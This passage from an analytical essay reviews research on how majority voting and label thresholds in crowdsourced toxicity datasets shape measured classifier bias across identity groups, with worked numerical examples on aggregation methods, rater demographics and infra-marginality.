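| 1 (always agree) | 40% and 30% | 10 | 10% and 5% | 5 | 2 |

Each change keeps its direction but is much smaller when the judgments are correlated. At a correlation of 0.25, voting widens the first gap by about 2 points instead of 5, and the ratio in the second example rises from 2 to 2.3 instead of 7.4. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of a similar mistake, treating repeated judgments by language models as independent. When the correlation reached 0.5 or more, a model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate by 8 to 23 points.

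Voting increases ratios in real data. Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as replies to non-toxic comments when labels came from one rater per comment, and 2.39 times as likely when they came from all raters. Part of that increase, however, occurs because the extra votes also classify the parent comments more accurately.

The table applies when raters agree equally well about both groups. If they don't, voting can create a gap that no single rater has. Suppose each of five raters flags 20% of the comments about each group. They agree completely about the first group, so 20% of its comments get every toxic vote and the rest get none. In the second group, every comment has an independent 20% chance of getting each rater's toxic vote. The majority then labels 20% of the first group's comments toxic and 5.8% of the second's. This is a gap of 14 points,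 although each rater's parity gap is zero and the square-root bound would therefore put the majority's gap at zero too.

### Synthetic crowds

Singer and colleagues tested their theory on artificial votes from crowds of 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 40 raters. Half of the items in each group were truly positive, so the true gap between the groups' positive rates was zero. Raters' accuracies ranged from 50% to 100% in one group and from 60% to 100% in the other. As the crowds grew, the gap in the labels approached zero under majority voting, the Bayesian rule and Dawid-Skene. They report that majority voting amplified the bias when there were fewer than 15 raters.

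The set-up cannot show that majority voting amplifies a gap between groups, because single raters have no gap to amplify. When half the items are positive, a rater who is right with probability p flags p/2 + (1 − p)/2 of them, which is one half in both groups. A majority of an odd number of raters also flags half on average. Any gap in the small crowds must therefore come from chance or from ties, which the half-or-more rule counts as positive and which are more common where raters are less accurate.

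In a second crowd, where most raters were wrong more often than right, the Bayesian rule still converged but majority voting did not. In a third, where raters' accuracies were between 49% and 51%, the Bayesian rule failed because the researchers could not estimate such small differences in accuracy well enough.

Another of their artificial datasets has 2,000 items with five raters each, and the truly positive share is 60% in one group and 40% in the other. The settings imply that an average rater flags 56% of items in the first group and 45% in the second, a gap of 11 points, while a majority of five flags about 59% and 42%, a gap of 17. Voting widens the gap here because it removes errors that had hidden part of the real 20-point difference. A wider gap in the labels can therefore be more accurate, but the votes alone aren't enough to tell when it is.

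### Comparisons on real votes

In earlier experiments on real crowds, *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) compared majority voting with Dawid-Skene and Learning from Crowds, a related method that estimates two error rates per rater. In one of the datasets, Crowd Judgement, groups of 20 people predicted whether each of 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, so the right answer does not depend on anyone's vote.

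Majority voting was right 65.8% of the time, with a parity gap of 16.6 points. The other two methods, which use more elaborate weighting, were barely more accurate, at 66.3% and 66.4%, and had gaps of about 18 points.

Dropping the raters with large gaps of their own did not work either. Many of them were accurate, so overall accuracy fell, and some items lost all their raters. Lazier and colleagues also trained classifiers on the combined labels and on the true ones. Those trained on the combined labels were between 2.5 and 7.6 points less accurate. They report that these classifiers were also less fair, but the evidence for this is unclear. They define the change as the true-label model's figure minus the combined-label model's, and by that definition their positive numbers mean larger gaps with the true labels.

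Lazier and colleagues' results for toxicity are harder to interpret. They report a parity gap of 60.7 points for majority voting on 14,000 comments from Jigsaw's data, whereas Singer and colleagues plot gaps of no more than about 6 points on a subset of 5,000. The larger gap and the ratio that Lazier and colleagues report imply toxic shares of about 66% and 5% in the two groups. No identity group that Borkan and colleagues list comes near 66%, so Lazier and colleagues probably divided the comments by something other than those groups.

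Singer and colleagues found that majority voting beat the Bayesian rule on their 5,000 Jigsaw comments, as measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments flagged. They attribute this to Jigsaw's raters being reliable and often judging only a few comments each, which makes individual accuracies hard to estimate. A simpler explanation may be that the "true" labels were probably majority labels themselves, since the toxicity labels in Jigsaw's data come from the raters' votes. That would give majority voting an obvious advantage. On Crowd Judgement, where the true labels are independent of the votes, the Bayesian rule did best.

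### Forcing the gap down

A dataset maker who considers the gap left by voting unfair can intervene before, during or after the vote. Li, Sun and Wang (2020) designed a method for each stage in *Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers*. Pre-TD removes bias from the raters' answers before combining them, FairTD corrects for it while combining them, and Post-TD changes the finished labels. FairTD was the most accurate at a given limit on the gap. In some settings it was also more accurate than methods without a fairness limit, because it discarded poor answers as well.

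FairTD models each vote as the true label plus the rater's bias for the relevant group plus random noise. It estimates the biases, corrects those that exceed the limit, weights raters by accuracy, and repeats until the gap is small enough. Singer and colleagues object that FairTD assumes the noise follows a bell curve even though votes are yes or no, and that nobody has proved the procedure converges. FairTD had not finished running on the Jigsaw subset after 30 hours.

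Their own method, FairCrowd, changes labels after the vote and took less than two seconds:

1. Take an estimate of the probability that each comment is toxic. For majority voting this is the vote fraction. Spread out estimates that bunch close to 1, which would make the next step unreliable.
2. Choose a limit ε for the gap, and find the number β that minimises the expected errors subject to that limit. The cutoff becomes ½ + β/(2π₁) in group 1 and ½ − β/(2π₀) in group 0, where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the dataset. The cutoff moves further in the smaller group.
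3. Label comments above their group's cutoff toxic and those below it non-toxic. For comments exactly at the cutoff, draw the label at random, with a probability that brings the gap within the limit.

The random draw is necessary because a few votes can produce only a few fractions. In the first five-rater example, with equally large groups and a limit of 5 points, FairCrowd moves the cutoffs to 0.6 and 0.4. In the group with the higher flag rate, comments with three toxic votes out of five are now exactly at the cutoff, and 55% of them keep their toxic label. The group's toxic share drops from 31.7% to 21.3%, while the other group's stays at 16.3%. Because of the draw, two comments about the same group with the same votes can get different labels.

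If the probabilities are correct, no other rule that keeps the gap within the limit makes fewer errors. If they are wrong, the gap still meets the limit, but the labels may be poor. In the experiments, FairCrowd had higher F1 scores than Post-TD, especially under strict limits. With majority voting, it did at least as well as FairTD wherever FairTD finished running. On 50,000 social media comments with few hateful examples, results varied more between test samples, and FairCrowd was only competitive with Post-TD.

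FairCrowd can only be as fair as its target, demographic parity, which requires similar shares of comments about each group to be labeled toxic. This is reasonable if the groups receive similar amounts of abuse and raters judge comments about them differently. But if comments about gay people contain more abuse than others, equal shares require labeling some of that abuse harmless or some harmless comments about other people toxic.

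## Whose judgement falls below the half mark

The half-or-more rule gives every rater one vote, so a judgement that only a small group shares rarely decides a label. Suppose everyone in one group recognises a coded insult as toxic and nobody else does, and the group makes up 13% of the rater pool, roughly the African American share of the US population. With four randomly drawn raters, the insult gets a toxic label only if at least two of them belong to the group, which happens in 8% of draws. The four include no member of the group in 57% of draws (0.87⁴) and exactly one in 34%. For a group that makes up 4.5% of the pool, a 2018 estimate of the LGBTQ share of the US population, the four include no member in 83% of draws and at least two in about 1%.

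Adding raters makes it more likely that someone from the group is included, but less likely that the group makes up half the votes. Ten raters include at least one member of the 13% group 75% of the time, but labelling the insult toxic now takes five votes, which the group supplies in only 0.5% of draws. If Yue is right that comments went to more raters when the first four disagreed, one rater recognising the insult would mostly have brought in others who didn't.

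A small group's objections can still lead to a toxic label if enough others object too. With four raters, a toxic label becomes more likely than not once about 39% of the pool objects. If the whole 13% objects, 30% of the rest of the pool must also object to reach that threshold. The other 87% can reach it on their own if 45% of them object.

The group has just as little power to prevent a toxic label. Suppose 60% of people outside the group find a comment toxic. Four raters produce a toxic label 82% of the time if the group is split the same way, and still do so 72% of the time if the whole group finds the comment harmless.

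### Three rater pools, the same comments

Real groups are seldom unanimous, so how much a majority vote hides depends on how far their judgements differ. Goyal and colleagues measured this by having three separate pools of raters judge the same 25,500 Civil Comments. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the control pool as neither. They sampled 8,500 comments that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mention neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, giving 382,500 sets of ratings.

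On average, the pools rated toxicity similarly. The odds of a more toxic rating were about 1.05 times as high for LGBTQ raters as for control raters, so if control raters called 9.6% of comments toxic, LGBTQ raters would call about 10% toxic. African American and control raters did not differ significantly on toxicity. The pools differed more on some related questions. The odds of seeing a threat were 1.22 times as high among LGBTQ raters as among control raters, and 1.40 times as high among African American raters. African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to see an insult (odds ratio 0.94).

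Even these small differences may be less certain than they look. The regression behind them has only three terms, too few to account for how strict each rater is. It seems to treat ratings by the same person as independent, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular comments. The African American pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one step on the four-step scale for about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did for almost the same share. The differences went in both directions. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters called a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour toxic, and no control rater did. Both examples come from the hundred largest differences, so they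 are far from typical.

When the African American and control pools differed by a full step, the control pool was more likely to find the comment toxic. Its mean was on the toxic side for about 58% of these comments, compared with 36% for the African American pool. For the LGBTQ comparison, the figures are 53% and 42%. The percentages printed in the paper are much lower, such as 7.2% and 4.5%, but they must be shares of all comments. This is because two means a full step apart cannot both be above zero on a scale that ends at 1, so nearly all comments with such a gap must be toxic according to at least one pool. Majority voting can therefore give toxic labels to comments that a minority considers harmless, as well as hide harm that a minority sees.

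Chance accounts for some of these disagreements. If 30% of a single pool would answer "toxic" and the rest "not toxic", two random panels of five from that pool would differ by a full step 8% of the time. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no difference. They take this as support for recruiting raters from the groups concerned. But comments about identities may be more contentious for everyone, in which case random panels would also disagree about them more often.

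Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each pool's ratings and compared the three with Perspective. The table shows each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one (0.5 is chance).

| Test set | Trained on LGBTQ pool | Trained on African American pool | Trained on control pool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
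| HateCheck (test sentences for hate speech detectors) | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.746 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did best of the three on the first two test sets and worst on Civil Comments. Since the Civil Comments labels come from the original raters' votes, its low score there may partly reflect disagreement between those raters and the LGBTQ raters. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a small dataset from specialised raters can produce a better classifier than a larger one from random raters. This happened only on HateCheck, where the control pool's classifier also beat Perspective, so the raters' identities cannot be the whole explanation.

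Training on ratings from one minority group did not reliably improve how a classifier handled comments about another. The researchers checked how well each classifier separated harmless comments containing an identity term from toxic comments without it. The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did better than the control classifier for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The one trained on African American ratings did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer".

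A group's own ratings may not be the best predictor of that group's judgements. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people about 1,500 pairs of comments based on Civil Comments. The comments in each pair were similar but mentioned different groups, and participants judged whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. Classifiers trained on one demographic group's answers did not usually predict that group better than classifiers trained on other groups' answers. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict regardless of which group supplied the training data.

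### Personal thresholds

A larger study found bigger differences between groups of raters, and even bigger ones between individuals. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each survey contained 20 comments, and each comment got five ratings. The researchers deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about, and all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments.

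With other traits held constant, the odds that LGBTQ+ participants called a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. If other participants gave 30% of comments that rating, LGBTQ+ participants would give it to 41%. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.13 times as high for members of a racial or ethnic minority. Religion had the strongest association, with people who called it very important having 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant. Men and women did not differ significantly.

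The LGBTQ+ difference is much larger than the one Goyal and colleagues found, possibly because the studies chose comments and raters differently. Goyal and colleagues used news comments and screened their raters with 50 practice questions, explaining any wrong answers, which may have taught all three pools a common standard. They also recruited only people aged 18 to 35.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could serve people who disagree. They looked for the threshold on Perspective's scores that best separated the comments participants wanted to see from those they didn't. A single threshold for everybody was right 37% of the time, while a separate threshold for each person was right 68% of the time on average. The paper reports this gain of 31 percentage points as a relative improvement of 86% in accuracy.

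Even that gain is probably inflated. The researchers describe no separate comments for testing, so they seem to have measured accuracy on the same few comments per person that they used to pick the thresholds. The comparison was also easy to beat. They chose the common threshold to maximise F1, which does not count comments that a filter correctly leaves alone, and the resulting filter hid most comments. The published figures imply that participants wanted to hide roughly 36% to 44% of comments, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 60% of the time.

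Thresholds for whole demographic groups helped much less. Separate thresholds by age raised accuracy from 37% to 44%. Thresholds by LGBTQ+ status made no difference, even though LGBTQ+ participants objected to more comments on average. Thresholds by race lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Two people from the same group may want very different comments hidden.

### What the outvoted raters said

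A rater outvoted four to one may belong to the group under attack, or may be a member of the majority group who misread the comment. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied outvoted judgements without knowing who made them. They used two datasets of social media posts rated for sexism, one with five raters per post and one with three.

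They compared majority labels with "minority aggregation", which gives each post the label that the fewest raters chose. In the five-rater dataset, this raised the share of posts labelled sexist only from 31.5% to 34.3%, but it changed the labels of about a third of posts. The raters were unanimous on 66% of posts, and the rule reverses the majority's label on the rest, so a post becomes sexist if one of five raters found it sexist and non-sexist if four did. The published shares imply that about 18% of all posts gained the sexist label and 16% lost it. Those that lost it make up about half of the posts that most raters had found sexist.

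The rule is therefore a way to examine minority votes rather than a plausible way to label a dataset. The same problem affects the classifiers that Pandya and colleagues trained on each set of labels. Those trained on minority labels labelled 43% and 49% of posts as sexist, compared with 31% and 28% for those trained on majority labels. The researchers say that the models amplified a bias in the labels. Training on so many reversed labels could also have made the models worse at distinguishing sexist posts from others, which would be consistent with the fall in their F1 scores from about 83% to 68%.

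The three-rater dataset also sorts sexist posts into 11 categories. Five of the rarer ones, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of labels under minority aggregation, 11% under majority voting and 12% when an expert decided. Pandya and colleagues conclude that minority votes often capture subtle or serious sexism that most raters overlook. Some of the increase would come from mistakes, because a rater who wrongly picks a rare category will usually be in the minority.

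To estimate how many dissenting votes were mistakes, they drew 100 disputed posts from each dataset. An expert counted a minority label as valid if someone could explain and justify it, and as noise if it looked like a slip or a misunderstanding. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements valid in the five-rater dataset and 76% in the other. In the second dataset, most of the valid disagreements arose because several categories fitted the post but raters could choose only one. Even by a standard that accepts any reasonable justification, then, roughly a quarter to a third of the disagreements were noise, which a method that preserves every dissenting vote would also keep.

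### Telling group differences from chance

A group's view can be lost in a majority vote only if its members share one. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this by comparing agreement inside a group of raters with agreement between the group and everyone else:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with other raters

A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, and higher values suggest a shared view. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers leave all the votes in place and repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters. If the resulting random groups often reach the observed value, it is not evidence that group membership is related to how people vote.

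*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* found low agreement within Goyal and colleagues' pools. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 among LGBTQ raters, 0.24 in the control pool and 0.20 among African American raters, compared with 0.18 to 0.21 between pools. Dividing each minority pool's internal agreement by its agreement with the control pool gives about 1.3 for LGBTQ raters and 1.1 for African American raters. The pools seem to differ, but most of the disagreement is between people in the same pool.

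Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used a statistical model that gives every rater a personal baseline, so a demographic difference counts only if it stands out from the ordinary variation between individuals. The regressions they list from earlier research, including Kumar and colleagues', lacked such baselines. In the two datasets they analysed in full, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some mattered in combination with the wording. For example, hateful words affected older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. The model is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed modest differences between groups.

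Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, that adding raters' demographics to models that predict individual toxicity ratings did not significantly improve the models. The fallacy in the title is to assume that what holds on average for a group, such as women, also holds for an individual member.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for polarization, meaning that raters form separate camps instead of spreading around one opinion. Suppose ten raters use a five-point scale, and the five answers get 5, 1, 0, 1 and 3 votes. As we move away from the most popular answer, the counts fall from 5 to 0 and then rise again. The largest rise between neighbouring answers is 2, from 1 to 3, and dividing it by the highest count, 5, gives a polarization score of 0.4. A distribution with one peak scores 0. Yes-or-no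 votes also always score 0, because there is no answer in between where the count could dip, so the measure needs the raters' original answers.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos asked whether some polarization cannot be attributed to any group of raters, known or unknown. For each comment, they searched for a set of at least three raters whose answers had only one peak. In two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, one of them Kumar and colleagues', some comments had no such set. In two datasets with roughly 70 to 120 raters per chatbot conversation, every conversation had one. They suggest that the small panels lacked members of some group that would have explained the split.

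What the researchers call inherent polarization may reflect little more than the size of the panels. Among 11 raters using a five-point scale, at least three must give the same answer, and any three who do form a set without polarization. With enough raters, such a set always exists, whether or not its members have anything else in common.

Their test for real demographic groups is more informative. It compares the average polarization inside a group with that of randomly chosen sets of raters of the same size:

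score = (polarization in the group − polarization in random sets) / (1 − polarization in random sets)

The paper says a positive score means the group disagrees with other raters, but under the formula, a positive score means members disagree among themselves more than random raters do, and a negative score means they disagree less.

Race had significant scores in three of the four datasets and gender in two, but the direction varied. In one hate speech dataset, women agreed with each other more than random raters did (−0.24) and men agreed less (0.09). African American raters agreed with each other slightly more than random raters in one chatbot dataset (−0.04), but less in the other (0.09) and in Kumar and colleagues' data (0.21). When a group's members agree less than random raters do, the group has no single judgement that a majority vote could suppress.

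The significance test may also be too lenient. As described, it compares the group's score with the average score of the random sets, and with 100 sets even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The shuffling test in GRASP measures how often random groups do as well as the real one, which is a stricter standard. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos had tried a test of that kind but found it took too much computing time.

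They estimate that attributing polarization reliably takes up to about 20 raters per comment, after which extra raters add little. Most Civil Comments have far fewer. When one of four raters objects, we can't tell from the votes alone whether the objection is a slip, a personal opinion or a view common in that rater's community.

### Whose standard should count

Even perfect data on who disagrees would not settle whose judgement a label should reflect. One position is to treat the majority's view as a community standard. Pandya and colleagues think this could suit large platforms such as Facebook or X, which may want to be confident that most users would find a post sexist before acting on it. They suggest a more sensitive rule for a Twitch stream that tolerates no sexism. A majority standard also applies one rule to everybody and doesn't require a platform to record anyone's identity.

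The main objection to majority voting is that people who do not suffer from abuse outvote its targets. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes a similar argument about the line between hateful and merely offensive posts. A rater pool also may not resemble a platform's users, which raises the question of whose majority should count. Goyal and colleagues add that whoever labels a benchmark in effect decides which classifiers researchers regard as the best.

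Goyal and colleagues would give more authority to the people a comment is about, because they are most affected and may recognise things that outsiders miss. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes the targeted group's labels as the gold standard. Its dataset contains about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three raters from the targeted group and three from outside it rated each post, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

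Chance could produce much of that figure. If 30% of a single pool of raters found a post toxic, the majority votes of two random trios from that pool would differ 34% of the time. But chance does not explain why outsiders were more often the ones to call a post toxic, particularly when it targeted women, LGBTQ+ people or Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw.

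The best objection to this position comes from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *ModelCitizens*. The study asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement on the 0-to-1 scale was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. With only 21 completed sets of ratings, from people recruited through AI research networks, the study is weak evidence about these communities as a whole. But it illustrates that when members of a group disagree, a majority vote within the group still outvotes some of them. Goyal and colleagues also leave open what to do when a comment concerns two groups whose raters disagree.

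A third position keeps several judgements instead of choosing one. *Modeling subjectivity* argues that subjective ratings should themselves serve as the ground truth. *The Consensus Trap* also favours plural approaches and cites a finding that changing the make-up of a jury of raters altered 14% of toxicity decisions. Lerner and colleagues combined classifiers trained on different demographic groups, giving each classifier equal weight. The combination predicted the answers of people who belong to several groups better than a single classifier that gave every rating equal weight.

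Equal weights still require someone to decide which groups to count, and other plural methods involve similar choices. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes adding rules learned from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority vote. In its method, a rule can only make content look more unsafe. This would help with an insult that the majority misses, but not with the comment about fearing for gay relatives, which LGBTQ raters considered harmless and most control raters did not.

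Plural labels also only postpone a moderator's decision to keep or remove a comment. Personal thresholds let each reader filter what they see, but the moderator still has to decide what the site allows. In 70% of the cases where participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey did not want to see a comment, they also thought the site should not allow it for anyone.

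## How moving the label threshold changes the measured bias

The label threshold is the number of raters who must object to a comment before it counts as toxic. A community that tolerates no sexism, like the Twitch stream that Pandya and colleagues imagine, could set it at one of four raters, while a site that wants to protect heated debate might set it at three. Changing the threshold changes how many comments count as toxic and how biased a classifier appears to be, even if the classifier flags exactly the same comments.

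### One classifier, four thresholds

Suppose four raters judge every comment, and they vote "toxic" more often on comments about group A than on comments about group B. The classifier does not take the group into account, and among comments with the same number of toxic votes, it flags the same share in both groups.

| Toxic votes out of four | Share of comments about A | Share of comments about B | Flagged, in both groups |
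|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 88% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| 2 | 9% | 3% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% | 65% |
| 4 | 3% | 1% | 85% |

With the usual threshold of two votes, the negatives in group A are the 70% of comments with no votes and the 12% with one. Group A's false-positive rate is (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.15) / 0.82, or 3.9%. For group B it is (0.88 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.15) / 0.94, or 2.8%. The same calculation for every threshold gives the following rates.

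| Votes needed for a toxic label | Toxic share, A and B | False-positive rate, A and B | Gap (points) | True-positive rate, A and B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% and 12% | 2.0% and 2.0% | 0 | 39.5% and 35.4% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 18% and 6% | 3.9% and 2.8% | 1.1 | 55.8% and 55.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 9% and 3% | 7.5% and 4.0% | 3.5 | 71.7% and 71.7% | 0 |
| 4 | 3% and 1% | 11.0% and 5.2% | 5.8 | 85.0% and 85.0% | 0 |

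If one vote is enough to label a comment toxic, the classifier has no false-positive gap, but it catches toxic comments about group A slightly more often. If three votes are needed, it catches toxic comments equally often across groups but wrongly flags comments about group A almost twice as often. Someone could therefore choose a threshold that makes the classifier look either fair or unfair to group A.

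The classifier flags about 13% of the comments about A and 6% of those about B in every row of the table, because moving the label threshold only changes which decisions count as mistakes. Moving the decision threshold changes which comments get flagged, so a platform that moves it trades one kind of mistake for another. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) tried a range of decision thresholds and found that raising the threshold shrank the gap in false-positive rates almost to zero while the gap in missed positives grew towards its maximum.

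Changing the threshold also changes summary scores. Koh and colleagues rank classifiers by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all groups defined by an identity and a label. In the example, it rises from 35% with a threshold of one vote to 85% with a threshold of four. They acknowledge that one could binarize the labels differently, but they don't report how that would affect the scores.

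### Error rates depend on the borderline comments

A false-positive rate is an average over all the negatives, and some negatives are harder than others. With a threshold of two votes, the hard ones are those with a single toxic vote. They make up 14.6% of the negatives in group A and 6.4% in group B. Since the classifier flags them 13 points more often than comments with no votes, the gap is 13 points times the difference between those shares, or 1.1 points. In general, if s(v) is the share of a group's comments with v toxic votes, f(v) is the share of such comments that the classifier flags, and m is the number of votes needed for a toxic label, then

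FPR = Σᵥ s(v) · f(v) / Σᵥ s(v), for v from 0 to m − 1.

The true-positive rate is the same average taken from m upwards. In the example, f(v) is the same for both groups, so any gap must come from s(v). Raising the threshold moves disputed comments, many of which the classifier flags, into the negatives. This raises the false-positive rate in both groups, but more in group A, which has more of these comments.

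The true-positive rates are equal in both groups at thresholds of two or more votes only because, in this example, comments with two, three and four votes occur in the proportions 3:2:1 in both groups. Lowering the threshold to one vote adds single-vote comments to the positives. The classifier misses most of these comments, which make up half of the positives in group B but only 40% in group A.

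In real data, moving the threshold relabels a much larger share of the positives than of the negatives. Ashktorab and colleagues note that raters in Civil Comments agreed far more about non-toxic comments than about toxic ones. Yue's figures are consistent with this, since about a third of the comments labelled toxic at 0.5 lose that label at 0.6.

The example assumes that classifiers do worst on comments that raters disagree about, and there is good evidence for this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* studied HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed about and 58% of those they disagreed about. A second classifier, trained on labels that kept the disagreement, did no better. At those rates, if raters disagreed about a quarter of the posts about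 one group and half of those about another, accuracy would be 74.5% for the first group and 69% for the second.

The labels on disputed posts depend partly on which raters happened to judge them, so even an excellent classifier would often predict a different label. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier is bad at classifying these posts. The first classifier's errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive are more worrying, because it made them with an average confidence of 0.71. A moderator who reviewed only the uncertain decisions would miss many of them.

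### Infra-marginality

Economists and statisticians have met this problem when testing for discrimination by people. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If most successful applicants from one group have about an 85% chance, and most from another about 95%, the second group will repay more often. An investigator who compares repayment rates might conclude that the bank demands more of the second group, although everyone met the same standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that such comparisons can mislead. They instead estimated the standard applied to each group together with the distribution of risk within it.

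The margin is the cutoff at which a decision changes. Discrimination in the sense of a double standard happens there. Error rates and repayment rates are called infra-marginal because they average over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it. They therefore depend on how many cases lie close to the cutoff and how many lie far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply the argument to algorithms. They define a person's risk as the probability of an outcome Y given the available information X, and look at how risk is distributed in each group. For a given X, Y and decision threshold, these distributions determine every common error rate. Groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, so using the same threshold for everyone will normally produce different error rates across those groups.

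Their main example is pretrial detention in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose a court detains everyone with an estimated risk of at least 25%. Black defendants who would not have reoffended are then detained more often than white ones. The least costly way to equalise the false-positive rates is to detain white defendants from a risk of 17% and Black defendants only from 31%. (One sentence in the paper has these two numbers the other way round, but that would widen the difference, and the sentences after it fit the order given here.)

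Whether a comment counts as toxic depends on the label threshold, so each row of the second table has its own Y. In the court example Y is fixed, because a rearrest either happens or doesn't. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that policy goals usually constrain the choice of outcome, but in fairness benchmarks the choice is mostly a convention. Ashktorab and colleagues, for example, say they used a threshold of 0.5 because earlier work did.

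### The same pattern in real groups

Results on the WILDS version of Civil Comments suggest that real gaps are at least partly infra-marginal. Koh and colleagues report results for eight identity groups from one type of classifier, which was trained to do about equally well on toxic and non-toxic comments. The toxic shares below come from their counts of test comments.

| Comments that mention | Toxic share | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
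|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 32% | 27.8% | 79.6% |
| White people | 28% | 26.6% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ people | 27% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslims | 23% | 19.3% | 72.1% |
| Men | 15% | 11.6% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 72.0% |
| Women | 14% | 10.0% | 73.7% |
| Christians | 9% | 7.4% | 69.2% |

The false-positive rates follow the toxic shares almost perfectly, with only one pair of neighbours out of order. Comments about white people have the second-highest rate, which would be surprising if the rates mainly reflected prejudice against minorities. (Overlap explains some of this, because a comment that mentions both Black and white people counts in both groups.)

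But a difference in the number of borderline comments probably can't explain the whole range from 7.4% to 27.8%. Suppose the classifier flagged 5% of the non-toxic comments that nobody objected to and 50% of those that somebody did. To get the rates in the table, about half of the non-toxic comments about Black people would need at least one objection, but only one in twenty of those about Christians. About one in four of all the non-toxic comments Yue examined had at least one objection, so one in twenty seems too low. The classifier may also have learned to treat the word "black" as a sign of toxicity, as Dixon and colleagues' early classifiers did with "gay".

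Koh and colleagues also raise the possibility that raters might disagree more often about comments that mention certain groups, which would make those groups' labels noisier and harder to predict. One way to check is to train a separate classifier on each group and see how well it performs. They could not do this because some groups have too little data. Comments about Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

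### Is the gap an artefact?

Such a gap is arguably an artefact, because the classifier in the example has a 40% chance of flagging a comment with two toxic votes, whichever group it mentions. Closing the 3.5-point gap measured at a threshold of three votes would require treating the groups differently. If we changed only the treatment of two-vote comments about group A, the classifier would have to flag 5% of them instead of 40%, while still flagging 40% of two-vote comments about group B. Members of group A who read the comments left unflagged might object.

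Equalising error rates can also make everybody worse off. In simulations in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint on group differences raised the classifier's error by 8–10%. In one case, a constraint meant to equalise false discovery rates (the share of flagged cases that are really negative) raised those rates for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately worsened their predictions for Black defendants, and the false-positive rates became equal once those predictions were barely better than chance (AUC 0.57). The original AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer information about Black defendants did not cause their higher false-positive rate.

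A group's false-positive rate can fall even if the classifier treats no one better. Suppose there are 1,000 comments about group A and the threshold is two votes. If people posted another 1,060 bland comments that mention the group, and no rater objected to any of them, the false-positive rate would fall from 3.9% to 2.8% and the gap would disappear. The classifier would still flag every harmless comment it flagged before. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar case in which police start arresting Black people for minor drug offences. The courts release these low-risk defendants, so the false-positive rate for Black defendants falls even though the policy harms Black people.

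### Or a real burden?

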